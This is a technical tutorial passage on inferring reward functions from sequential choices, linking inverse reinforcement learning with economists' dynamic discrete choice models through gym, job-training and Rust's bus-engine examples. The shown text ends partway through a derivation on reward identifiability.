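# Inferring Rewards from the Choices of Forward-Looking People Who Differ

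## The problem of reading preferences from behaviour over time

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a person's reward function from the decisions they make over time. The reward function assigns a number to how good it is for the person to take each action in a given situation, counting any drawbacks. Economists call this number utility, and they work on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice (DDC), a family of models in which people pick among a few options while anticipating later consequences. The observer sees situations and actions but never the rewards.

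Consider a woman who renews her gym membership every month for a year. She may enjoy exercising. She may dislike it and go anyway, because she wants to be healthy later. She may have a habit, so that having gone last month is what makes going this month easy. Or she may simply be keener than most members, in a way that nothing in the gym's records would show, in which case her renewals are a poor guide to anyone else's. All of these fit twelve renewals in a row. They part ways once something changes: the gym raises its price, an injury keeps her away for two months, or she finds a less tiring way to stay fit. (She may also have forgotten to cancel, but that is a fact about how well she plans and not about what she wants.)

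### States, actions and planning

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that both use the same framework, the Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* s is everything about the present situation that bears on the decision, such as whether the gym member is currently fit. An *action* a is one of her options, which are to pay and go this month or to skip it. The *transition probability* p(s′|s,a) is the chance that state s′ comes next if she takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, so any part of the past that still matters has to be included in the state. The *reward* r(s,a) is what she gets from the action now. The *discount factor* β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. At β = 0.9, a reward one month away counts for 90%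 as much as the same reward now, and a reward two months away counts for 81% as much.

A *policy* π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations. Here it always means a person's decision rule.) Someone who plans perfectly follows the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, and the Bellman equation describes what that person can expect:

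$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

V(s) is the value of being in state s and choosing well from then on. The expression in square brackets is the choice-specific value Q(s,a), the reward of the action plus the discounted expected value of what follows. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a comparison of this month's options accounts for their consequences years ahead. The equation has exactly one solution when β is below 1. A simple way to find it is to start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the error by at most β, so the procedure is slow when β is close to 1.

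An invented example shows how planning affects the inference. Suppose that being fit is worth 5 a month to the gym member, the effort of going is worth −1.5, and β is 0.9. Going this month makes her fit next month, and skipping leaves her unfit. Her current fitness doesn't affect what she can do next, so V(fit) is exactly 5 higher than V(unfit). For this member, the investor, going therefore beats skipping by −1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 3. Another member, the enthusiast, doesn't care about fitness but values being at the gym at 3 a month more than an evening at home. Going beats skipping by 3 for the enthusiast too.

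Both women go to the gym every month, so no record of their monthly choices could distinguish them. Now suppose both start cycling to work, which keeps them fit whether or not they go to the gym. The investor's comparison falls to −1.5, so she stops going. The enthusiast's is still 3, so she continues. Their rewards were always different, but their choices differed only after the transition probabilities changed. Someone who had merely copied their policy, "go every month", would have wrongly predicted that the investor would keep going.

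### Weighing one reward against another

Taken literally, the Bellman equation makes people too predictable. Apart from ties, it gives one best action in each state, so the investor should go every month, and one skipped month would refute the reward assumed for her. But real people do different things in the same recorded state. Rawat and Rust describe how economists account for this by adding a taste shock, a part of each option's reward that the person sees and the observer does not, such as the effect of a cold or of friends being in town. She still picks the best option, but her choices look random to the observer. The soft Bellman equation includes these shocks in the planning. With shocks of the usual kind on a standard scale, she goes in about 95% of months if going has an advantage of 3, and in about 70% if the advantage is 0.85.

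Once every action has a probability, the observer can score each candidate reward by its *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed choices if that candidate were the true reward. Twelve renewals in a row have probability 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54 under the enthusiast's reward. They have probability 0.70¹² ≈ 0.014 under the reward of a lukewarm member, whose advantage for going is 0.85. The twelve renewals are therefore about 39 times as likely under the enthusiast's reward.

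That factor alone does not settle how probable each reward is, because lukewarm members might be far more common to begin with. A *prior* is the probability that the observer gives each candidate before looking at the data. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood into a *posterior*, the probability of each candidate after the data D have come in:

$$P(r\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'}P(D\mid r')\,P(r')}$$

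If the lukewarm reward has a prior of 60% and the enthusiast's and the investor's rewards have 20% each, then after twelve renewals the lukewarm reward falls to about 4% and the other two rise to 48% each. The renewals nearly rule out the lukewarm reward, but they can't separate the other two, because their likelihoods are identical. If the prior had favoured investment over enjoyment by three to one, the posterior would too, and a hundred more renewals would not change that ratio.

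Ramachandran and Amir (2007) brought this reasoning into IRL. They combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over possible reward functions, whereas earlier methods had picked out a single one. A posterior of 48% on enjoyment expresses one observer's uncertainty about one person's reward, not the share of gym members who enjoy exercise. A model can estimate how rewards vary among people only if someone has built that variation into it.

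### Two fields with different uses for a reward

DDC came first, in the 1980s, as a branch of structural econometrics, in which researchers try to recover the preferences and beliefs behind economic behaviour rather than only summarise it. The standard example of DDC is a 1987 paper by John Rust, co-author of the survey above. It studies Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. For each bus in each period, Zurcher either replaced the engine or kept running it at a rising cost. The state is the mileage, the actions are "keep" and "replace", and Rust estimated the costs that would explain Zurcher's choices.

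Economists want such estimates mostly for counterfactuals, which are predictions of behaviour under rules or prices that differ from those in the data. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data provide almost no evidence of how Danes would respond to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what consumers want from cars under the existing tax, assumed that these tastes would stay the same if the tax changed, and solved their model again under other tax rates. In the simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

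IRL arose more than a decade after DDC. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust say the two fields originated independently. That seems right about the methods, though Russell's extended abstract already cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on labour demand and a manuscript by Rust on whether people obey Bellman's principle.

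Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards for two reasons. The first was scientific, to model how humans and animals learn. The second was practical, because reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, needs somebody to supply the reward. That is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Nobody knows how to write down a reward for clearing a table, but a person can demonstrate the task, and IRL infers a reward from the demonstration for the machine to maximise. Ng and Russell also argued that a reward is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. They recognised that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, as the investor and the enthusiast illustrate, and their algorithms needed an extra rule for choosing among them.

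Economists and cognitive scientists still often want to analyse the recovered reward itself, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes, while machine-learning researchers more commonly use it to forecast or imitate an expert on new problems. This difference affects how much a wrong reward matters. A robot that clears the table well succeeds even if its reward differs from the demonstrator's, but an economist who mistakes investors for enthusiasts will forecast wrongly when something like the cycling comes along.

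### The single-utility model

The usual model in value learning, the part of AI research concerned with getting machines to learn what people want, is the single-utility model. It assumes that there is one reward function r, the same for every observation, and that every recorded action, whoever took it and whenever, came from the policy that r implies. In practice r depends on a list of unknown numbers θ. Often it is a weighted sum of known features, a form that Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use throughout. For the gym, θ might hold the weights on effort, fitness and price. If a_it and s_it are the action and state of person i in period t, and the transition probabilities are known, the likelihood is

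$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\pi_\theta(a_{it}\mid s_{it})$$

where N is the number of people and T_i the number of periods for person i. This is the choice part of the standard DDC likelihood in Rawat and Rust. The actions and states carry the subscripts i and t, and θ carries neither. For the purposes of inference, a thousand people observed for a year are one person observed for a thousand years.

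The assumption is a little weaker than it sounds, because r can depend on anything in the state. If the records include age and income, the fitted reward for fitness can be higher for sixty-year-olds than for twenty-year-olds, and one person's tastes can change as she ages. The model cannot capture differences or changes in taste that come from something the records leave out.

Value learning adopted the model because it described the data. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) treated an expert demonstrating a task as maximising one unknown reward. They conceded that their algorithm might never recover that reward, but showed that the resulting policy would still do nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, which is enough for teaching a machine one skill. There is little doubt about whose reward is being inferred when one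 pilot flies a helicopter through a set of manoeuvres, or when the data come from Harold Zurcher, who was also one man doing one job.

The assumption was then applied to data from many people. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, motivates the subject with groups of workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons and physicians deciding on treatments. But his formal data set comes from "a single expert policy", which he calls part of the canonical setup of both DDC and IRL. The largest published real-world application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences that Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, so pooling travellers can clearly be useful. But some Google Maps users would add ten minutes to a trip to avoid a motorway while others never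 would, and a single reward fitted to all of them may not describe any of them. With enough data, the posterior will usually tighten around whatever reward best fits the pooled data, however much the people differ.

Three features of ordinary human data make the inference harder than it was with the helicopter pilot. Foresight differs from the other two because the single-utility model allows for it and both IRL and DDC assume it. But it rules out the simpler reading of choices in static models, where picking an option shows that its immediate reward was higher. The investor picks the option with the lower immediate reward every month. Any error about what she expects to follow from going, or about how much she discounts it, distorts the estimate of what she likes.

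Hidden differences between people directly violate the model's assumption that everyone shares one reward θ. The natural fix is to give each person i their own reward θ_i. But twelve monthly choices provide very little information about one person's θ_i, so the observer has to borrow information from the other members without assuming that they are all alike. One way is to sort people into a few hidden types, where everyone of the same type shares a reward.

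Persistence concerns the other missing subscript, t. Standard DDC models draw taste shocks independently each period, which Rawat and Rust call a restrictive assumption that economists make for computational reasons. But a real dislike of exercise carries over from month to month, and so does habit, in which past choices change present rewards. Persistence is also hard to distinguish from hidden differences between people. Lukewarm members tend to drop out early, so those left after a year are mostly keen, and the renewal rate rises with length of membership even if nobody has formed a habit or changed their mind. An observer who assumes that everyone has the same reward function, and lets it depend on length of membership, would conclude from this rise that going to the gym makes people like it.

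## How a forward-looking choice becomes a probability

The softmax formula turns the gym member's advantage of 3 into a 95% chance of going. Economists derive it from an assumption about taste shocks, and machine-learning researchers from an assumption about randomness in behaviour. In both cases, the formula includes the person's plans for the future, so an observer who fits it to her choices can allow for what she expects to happen next.

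### From taste shocks to the softmax

In state s, action a gives the member r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is this month's taste shock for that action. She picks the action with the highest total, Q(s,a) + ε(a). The observer sees only s, but if he assumes a distribution for the shocks, he can work out how often each action will have the highest total.

Nearly everyone assumes the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, because it makes the algebra short. A Gumbel variable with location ν and unit scale falls below x with probability exp(−e^−(x−ν)). Kang sets out the derivation. Let ν_a be the location of the total for action a, and let the shocks be independent. The largest total is below x only if every total is below x, so the probabilities multiply:

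$$P(\text{largest total}\le x)=\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\nu_a)}\big)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\log S)}\big),\qquad S=\sum_a e^{\nu_a}$$

The right-hand side is another Gumbel distribution, with location log S. A Gumbel variable's mean lies 0.577 above its location. If each shock has mean zero, then ν_a = Q(s,a) − 0.577, the constants cancel, and the expected value of the best option is

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

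The choice probability takes one more step. Action a wins when its total equals some x and all the other totals lie below x. Adding up over every possible x gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\int e^{-(x-\nu_a)}\exp\!\big(-S e^{-x}\big)\,dx=\frac{e^{\nu_a}}{S}=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_b \exp Q(s,b)}$$

This is the softmax, which economists call the multinomial logit. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the Q-values, and a difference of 3 gives the action with the higher Q-value a probability of 1/(1 + e^−3) ≈ 0.95.

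Next month the member will again see fresh shocks and again pick the best total, so V(s′) is also what she can expect from arriving in state s′. Putting it into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')$$

The ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum where this one has the logarithm of a sum. The log-sum always exceeds the maximum, by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The gap is what she gains from being able to respond to the shocks. If going and skipping both have a Q of 0, V is log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the larger of the two shocks averages 0.69. Repeated substitution still converges to the only solution, and each round still multiplies the error by at most β.

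Multiplying every reward and every shock by the same positive number doesn't change any choice, so we can set the scale of the shocks to 1. Rewards are then measured relative to that scale. A reward of 3 for one person and 1 for another may therefore mean that the first person cares more, or that her moods and circumstances vary less.

The short algebra depends on what Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, called the conditional independence assumption, which he admitted was strong. It has two parts. First, this month's shocks carry no information about next month's beyond what the recorded state already shows. Second, they affect next month's state only through the action the member takes. For example, a cold that keeps her at home this month can make her less fit next month only by keeping her at home, and it must not make another cold more likely.

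Assuming that the shocks are independent across actions causes a separate problem. Suppose going to the gym and staying home are equally good, so she goes half the time. Then an identical gym opens next door. The softmax treats it as a third option with its own shock, so the probability that she exercises rises to two-thirds. But whatever makes her feel like exercising would make both gyms attractive, so the true probability should hardly change. Normally distributed shocks can be correlated across actions, but Rawat and Rust note that such shocks give no formula for either V or the choice probabilities, so the computer has to approximate both.

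### The same equations from an entropy bonus

Suppose instead that there are no taste shocks, and that the member chooses the probabilities themselves. Write q_a for the probability she gives to action a. On top of her expected reward she receives a bonus equal to the entropy of her choice, H(q) = −Σ q_a log q_a, a measure of unpredictability. It is 0 if she is certain to take one action and log 2 if she tosses a fair coin between two. In state s she solves

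$$\max_q\ \sum_a q_a\,Q(s,a)+H(q)$$

subject to the probabilities adding to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to q_a to zero gives Q(s,a) − log q_a − 1 − η = 0, where η is the same constant for every action. So q_a is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is the softmax again. Substituting it back makes the maximum equal to log Σ exp Q(s,a), the same V as before, and the soft Bellman equation follows.

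Kang states as a theorem that, given the same reward and discount factor, a model with mean-zero, unit-scale Gumbel shocks and a model with an entropy bonus of weight 1 produce the same Q, policy and distribution of recorded histories. An observer therefore could not determine which model is right from any amount of data on states and actions.

The two accounts agree because a person takes an unlikely action only when its shock is large. When she chooses action a, its shock averages −log π(a|s), which is 3.0 for a choice probability of 5% and 0.05 for one of 95%. Averaged over her choices, the shock of the chosen action equals the entropy H, so the entropy bonus in one account is the average value of the hidden reasons in the other.

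In DDC the person always has a definite best action but the observer doesn't know all her reasons, whereas in the entropy version she randomises on purpose. Rawat and Rust object that people have no clear economic reason to care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one possible answer, a 2015 model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which learning about the options takes effort and the best way to choose, given that effort, follows the softmax. But that model covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would mean tracking what the person has learned so far.

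Brian Ziebart and colleagues avoided the question in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL, which uses entropy as the observer's rule for choosing among policies. As Rawat and Rust explain it, the observer first summarises the demonstrations by their discounted feature counts. A feature is a recorded quantity on which the reward may depend, such as distance driven, and its discounted count is its total over a history, with later periods weighted down by β. Many policies reproduce these counts, so the observer picks the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond the counts. The solution is the softmax, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The weights are the multipliers that make the policy's feature counts match those of the demonstrations.

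The word "causal" refers to a correction to the group's 2008 method, which maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. A trajectory can be unpredictable because the person varies her actions or because the world is uncertain. The older method counted both kinds of randomness, so it favoured actions with risky outcomes merely because those outcomes were hard to predict. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the actions. The two methods are equivalent when the outcomes of actions are certain.

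Which account is true makes no difference when predicting choices from a fixed menu, but it can matter when judging how a change affects people. Suppose the member whose two options both have a Q of 0 loses one of those options. If hidden reasons explain her varied choices, she loses the equivalent of 0.69 units of reward. If she was choosing carelessly between options she values equally, she loses nothing. Economists who use DDC models to evaluate taxes count the 0.69 as a loss.

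A third version has a nearly identical formula. The choice rule in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL is also a softmax, but, as Rawat and Rust point out, it uses the Q from the ordinary Bellman equation. The person in that model makes random errors but plans as if she will make none. Rust had objected to this kind of set-up in 1987, arguing that an economist who assumes optimal behaviour and then adds errors to it contradicts his own theory, because the person's plan ignores those errors.

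### Training now for a payoff later

A small example shows what foresight does to an estimate. A worker can take a training course or rest. Training costs her 1 now and pays 2 next period, resting gives 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the shocks have unit scale. Then

$$Q(\text{train})=-1+0.9\times 2=0.8,\qquad Q(\text{rest})=0$$

and she trains with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.69. (If she faced the same decision every period, both Q-values would be higher by about 10.5, the discounted value of all the later decisions, and the 69% would not change.)

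An observer sees many such workers, of whom 69% train. If he knows about the later payoff, he solves r + 1.8 = log(0.69/0.31) = 0.8 for the immediate reward r and gets −1. If he ignores foresight, he attributes the choice to the immediate reward alone and gets +0.8. He then concludes that people enjoy training, when they actually dislike it and do it for the later payoff.

His model fits the data perfectly. It predicts the same 69% as the true model, so the likelihoods are equal and a larger sample would only make him more confident in the wrong sign. The error appears when somebody withdraws the later payoff. Q(train) then drops to −1, and the true model predicts that 27% will train. The short-sighted model leaves out the later payoff, so it still predicts 69%.

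If the payoff had varied in the data, say 2 for some workers and 0 for others, the observer could have noticed that more people train when it is high. A single choice frequency cannot show this. Rust's study of bus engines used more informative data, because the same man faced the same decision at many mileages.

### Fitting a reward to Harold Zurcher

Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust estimated his model on the 104 newest, which supplied 8,156 monthly observations and 60 engine replacements. Across the whole fleet, Zurcher replaced engines after anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles of use. Without taste shocks, his best policy would be to replace every engine once it reached a certain mileage, but no single threshold could produce that spread.

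Rust's taste shocks stand for things Zurcher knew that the odometer doesn't show. A bad shock to keeping the engine might be a failed component, and a bad shock to replacing it might mean that every service bay was full. The recorded state x is the mileage since the last replacement, sorted into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. In the simplest version of the model the rewards are

$$r(x,\text{keep})=-0.001\,\theta x,\qquad r(x,\text{replace})=-RC$$

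where θ measures how quickly the monthly running cost rises with mileage and RC is the cost of a replacement. Running costs with a fresh engine count as zero, because a cost that is the same under both actions cannot affect the choice.

The likelihood of the records has a part for mileage and a part for choices. Rust began with the mileage part, which needs no theory of Zurcher's behaviour. In a typical month, a bus stayed in its mileage bin with probability 0.35, moved up one bin with probability 0.64 and moved up two with probability 0.01. Rust then assumed that Zurcher expected these same probabilities. This assumption, called rational expectations, fails if people misjudge the future.

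To estimate θ and RC, Rust devised the *nested fixed point algorithm*, which runs one loop inside another. The outer loop tries values for θ and RC. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for those values, which gives a replacement probability for every mileage bin. The program then multiplies the probabilities of what Zurcher did in each of the 8,156 months to get the likelihood. The outer loop adjusts θ and RC to raise the likelihood, and the inner loop solves the equation again. Finally, he re-estimated everything jointly, including the mileage probabilities, and the results barely changed.

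The inner loop does most of the planning. Rust solved it with a version of Newton's method, which took about two steps. Simple substitution would have been extremely slow because he set the monthly discount factor at 0.9999. On an IBM personal computer, each solution took about a minute, and each evaluation of the likelihood on some 16,000 observations took four minutes.

Rust also fitted the model with a discount factor of 0, which assumes Zurcher cares only about the current month. This applies the short-sighted observer from the training example to real data. Replacing an engine in these buses cost the company about $8,062 on average, and dividing that by the estimate of RC gives the factor that converts the model's costs into dollars.

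| Discount factor | RC | θ | Implied extra running cost per month at 200,000 miles | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 9.76 | 2.63 | about $87 | −6,055.3 |
| 0 | 7.31 | 70.28 | about $3,100 | −6,061.6 |

A new engine reduces running costs for years. A forward-looking Zurcher adds up all those savings, so a modest monthly difference is enough to explain his replacements. A short-sighted one counts only a single month's saving, so that saving must be enormous to explain why he ever replaces an engine. The short-sighted estimate implies that an engine with 200,000 miles on it costs $3,100 a month more to run than a new one. At that rate, the extra running costs would add up to the price of a new engine in under three months, yet many of Zurcher's engines ran well past 200,000 miles. The short-sighted estimate has the right sign here, but it is about 36 times too large if the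 forward-looking one is correct.

The forward-looking model also fits better. Twice the gap in log-likelihood is 12.78, and if Zurcher were short-sighted, a value that high would turn up about 4 times in 10,000. (Rust's table prints this probability as 0.0035, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the estimation and found a small coding error that put buses in the wrong mileage bin in the months when they got a new engine. Correcting the error changes the statistic to 12.94 and doesn't alter the conclusion.

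There are two reasons to think the evidence is weaker than the 4 in 10,000 suggests. The first is that the result pools buses of different kinds. Engines in the newer buses cost about 25% more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles sooner on average than those in the 1975 buses, and separate estimates of θ are 4.83 for the newer buses and 2.29 for the older. Within each group the evidence against short-sightedness is much weaker, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05. If each group has its own costs but Zurcher has one discount factor, the two groups' statistics add up to 8.5, for a probability of about 0.004. That still counts against short-sightedness, but the probability is ten times the pooled figure.

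The second, more serious reason is that the comparison assumes running costs rise linearly with mileage. When Rust used a quadratic cost curve instead, the statistic fell to 2.8, too small to reject short-sightedness at the usual 5% level. When he let the cost be any function of mileage, the two discount factors fitted the data exactly equally well. A flexible enough reward can account for whatever foresight would have explained, because rewards are not unique in general. The best evidence that Zurcher looked ahead is therefore the implausible $3,100, which a mechanic could check against actual fuel and repair bills, though Rust did not have them.

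### Reading values off choice frequencies

The nested algorithm becomes impractical when there are many states. The work in each Newton step grows with the cube of the number of states, so adding a recorded variable with 90 possible values multiplies that work by 729,000. The algorithm must also compute a new solution for every guess in the outer loop.

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way round this in 1993. Rawat and Rust describe their method, known as the conditional choice probability estimator, as the main alternative to solving the model repeatedly. It relies on a rearrangement of the softmax:

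$$V(s)=Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\qquad\text{for every action } a$$

In the training example, V is log(1 + e^0.8) ≈ 1.17. Subtracting the log of an action's probability from its Q gives the same value, whether the action is training (0.8 − log 0.69 ≈ 1.17) or resting (0 − log 0.31 ≈ 1.17). So we can calculate how good it is to be in a state from the Q of any one action and how often people take that action there. We can estimate that frequency from the data without any theory.

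Zurcher's problem is an especially clean case. Replacing an engine resets the mileage to zero, so Q(x, replace) is the same at every mileage x. It therefore drops out when the observer compares the values of two mileages, which leaves

$$V(x)-V(x')=\log\pi(\text{replace}\mid x')-\log\pi(\text{replace}\mid x)$$

If Zurcher replaces 1% of engines a month at one mileage and 4% at another, then a bus at the second mileage is worth log 4 ≈ 1.39 units less to him than a bus at the first, or about $1,150 less at the forward-looking exchange rate. The observer can calculate this difference from the two percentages without solving a Bellman equation.

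Most problems have no such reset, and then the estimator works in two steps. First, the observer estimates the choice probabilities and the transition probabilities from the data. Second, he uses them to work out what a person who takes action a in state s and afterwards behaves like the people in the data can expect to accumulate. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a), then the expected discounted total of each feature does not depend on θ. Call the list of these totals R(s,a), and let E(s,a) be the expected discounted value of the future taste shocks, which the observer gets from the −log π terms. Then

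$$Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot R(s,a)+E(s,a)$$

The observer needs to solve the linear equations for R and E only once. After that, estimating θ is an ordinary logit, the same as for one-off choices, with R in place of the immediate features f. The short-sighted observer's mistake is to run that logit on f.

This saves computation but is less precise, because errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into R and E. Zurcher's records contain only sixty replacements spread over 90 mileage bins, so many bins have none, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The observer has to smooth the frequencies across neighbouring mileages first, and the estimate of θ then depends on how he smooths. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed repeating the estimation, each time replacing the frequencies with the smoother choice probabilities that the model implies at the latest estimate of θ.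 Rawat and Rust report that if the repeated estimates converge, they reach the same estimate as the nested algorithm applied to the choices, usually with less computation.

### Matching feature counts

Maximum causal entropy IRL reaches its estimate by a route that looks different. Rawat and Rust give the gradient that its algorithm follows, the direction in which to change the feature weights θ:

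$$\nabla_\theta=\underbrace{\text{average discounted feature counts in the data}}_{\text{from the demonstrations}}-\underbrace{\text{expected discounted feature counts under }\pi_\theta}_{\text{from the model}}$$

In the backward pass of each round, the program solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, which gives a policy. In the forward pass, it follows that policy from the starting states and calculates how much of each feature a person would accumulate. It then raises a feature's weight if the demonstrators accumulated more of it than the model predicts, and lowers the weight if they accumulated less. The search stops when the predicted and observed amounts match.

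In the training example, suppose the immediate reward for training is the only unknown, and the later payoff is known to be 2. The feature is whether the worker trains, and its count in the data is 0.69. Starting from a reward of 0, Q(train) is 1.8 and the model predicts 0.86. The gradient is 0.69 − 0.86 = −0.17, so the reward falls until it reaches −1, where the model also predicts 0.69. If the model ignores the later payoff, the same procedure starts from a prediction of 0.50, and the reward rises to +0.8.

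For Zurcher, the features would be the mileage on the engines he kept and the number of engines he replaced. Fitting his reward means finding the θ and RC at which a simulated Zurcher would produce the same discounted totals of these features as the real one. The simulated Zurcher may still replace engines at different mileages.

Rawat and Rust present this as equivalent to maximum likelihood, because the gradient of the log-likelihood is the same difference in counts. Strictly, that is true of a likelihood that weights the choice in period t by β^t, whereas Rust's weights every month equally. The two likelihoods can therefore give slightly different estimates from finite data, although both estimates approach the true reward as the data grow if the model is right. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the weights β^t are almost equal.

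Ziebart's group applied their early version to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data they had held back. This tested only prediction, whereas Rust also needed to estimate the costs correctly because he wanted to know how many engines Madison would buy at a different price.

### Estimating without a model of what happens next

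All three methods need the transition probabilities. These are easy to write down for a bus that moves up a bin or stays put, but nobody knows how to write them down for a shopper whose state includes every past purchase, or for a reader deciding whether to open the next chapter of a novel. Newer estimators use the recorded transitions directly instead of specifying their probabilities. Such methods are called model-free in machine learning.

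Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, keep the two-step structure and change how the observer computes R and E. They approximate R(s,a) by a weighted sum φ(s,a)·ω of functions φ chosen in advance, such as powers of the mileage. The weights ω have to satisfy

$$\text{average over the data of}\quad \varphi(s,a)\,\big[f(s,a)+\beta\,\varphi(s',a')\cdot\omega-\varphi(s,a)\cdot\omega\big]=0$$

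where s′ and a′ are the state and action that actually came next. The expression in brackets is the *temporal difference*. It compares the predicted total from today onwards with today's feature plus the discounted prediction from tomorrow onwards. In any single month the two will disagree because of chance, but over the whole data set the disagreements should average out and show no pattern that φ could pick up. The equation is linear in ω, so one small calculation solves it, even when the state is continuous and there are no bins at all.

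When states and actions are few, temporal differences with a suitable φ reproduce the ordinary two-step estimate exactly. In large or continuous problems the approximation adds error, and Adusumilli and Eckardt supply a correction that keeps this error from distorting the estimate of θ. Someone who knows the correct form of the transition probabilities will still do better with Rust's method, which can use that knowledge. Temporal differences become the better choice as the transitions get more complicated to describe.

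The reward in this method is usually a weighted sum of known features. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) removes that restriction with an algorithm called GLADIUS, in which a neural network represents Q. The network has to make the observed choices likely and also satisfy the soft Bellman equation, and the second requirement is hard to meet without transition probabilities. Minimising the average squared temporal difference over the recorded transitions, which is the obvious approach, penalises the correct answer. Suppose a state leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 4. The correct expected value is 2, but every recorded transition differs from it by 2 and adds to the penalty. A flexible network can reduce the penalty by making the values of the two later states closer together than they should be.

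GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the expected next value. The algorithm uses the gap between that average and the recorded outcomes to estimate how much of the squared error is due to chance, then subtracts that amount. The reward is then r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β × (expected next value). This identifies a single reward only if the researcher knows the reward of one anchor action in every state, such as resting in the training example.

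Kang and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to the true Q and that the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true functions, which nobody can verify in an application. Their experiments use simulated data, including Rust's bus problem and a version of it with a very large state space, and GLADIUS matches or beats the existing methods. Simulations are the right place to check whether an estimator recovers a reward, because the true reward is known only there. They can't show how well the method works when people violate its assumptions, most of which it shares with Rust's. In particular, using the recorded transitions in place of a person's expectations still assumes rational expectations, but there is no transition model to make that assumption visible.

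Kang and colleagues add that a researcher can also make forecasts without transition probabilities, by attaching the estimated rewards to the recorded transitions and running a reinforcement learning algorithm on them. This should work for a change in rewards, such as a coupon, because the old transitions still describe what follows from each action. It can't work for the gym member who starts cycling to work. The old records contain no month in which she skipped the gym and stayed fit, so the researcher has to add that new outcome to the model. Rawat and Rust therefore hold that forecasts under changed dynamics still need an explicit model of those dynamics.

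## What choices can and cannot reveal about a reward

Suppose an observer has enough data to know the exact probability of every action in every state. He also knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and the softmax model is true. He still can't work out the reward, because infinitely many rewards lead to exactly the same choice probabilities. Economists say that the reward is not *identified*, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it.

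### Many rewards, one policy

The softmax depends only on differences between Q-values in the same state, so the gym member goes 95% of the time whether her two Q-values are 3 and 0 or 103 and 100. Her choices therefore reveal the difference between the Q-values but not their overall level. That level wouldn't matter in a one-off choice, but it matters over a series of choices because it determines how much effort reaching the state is worth.

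To find other rewards that fit, take any reward r and any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)$$

This works like a loan. The person receives the discounted expected value of h(s′) now and pays back h(s′) when she arrives in s′. To check that her choices stay the same, guess that the new Q-values are Q(s,a) − h(s). The new V is then V(s) − h(s), and the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation becomes

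$$r'(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,[V(s')-h(s')]=Q(s,a)-h(s)$$

The guess satisfies the equation, which has only one solution, so the guess is that solution. Every Q-value in a state has moved by the same amount, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Machine-learning researchers call this change to the reward *reward shaping*.

No other rewards fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this by rearranging the softmax into

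$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

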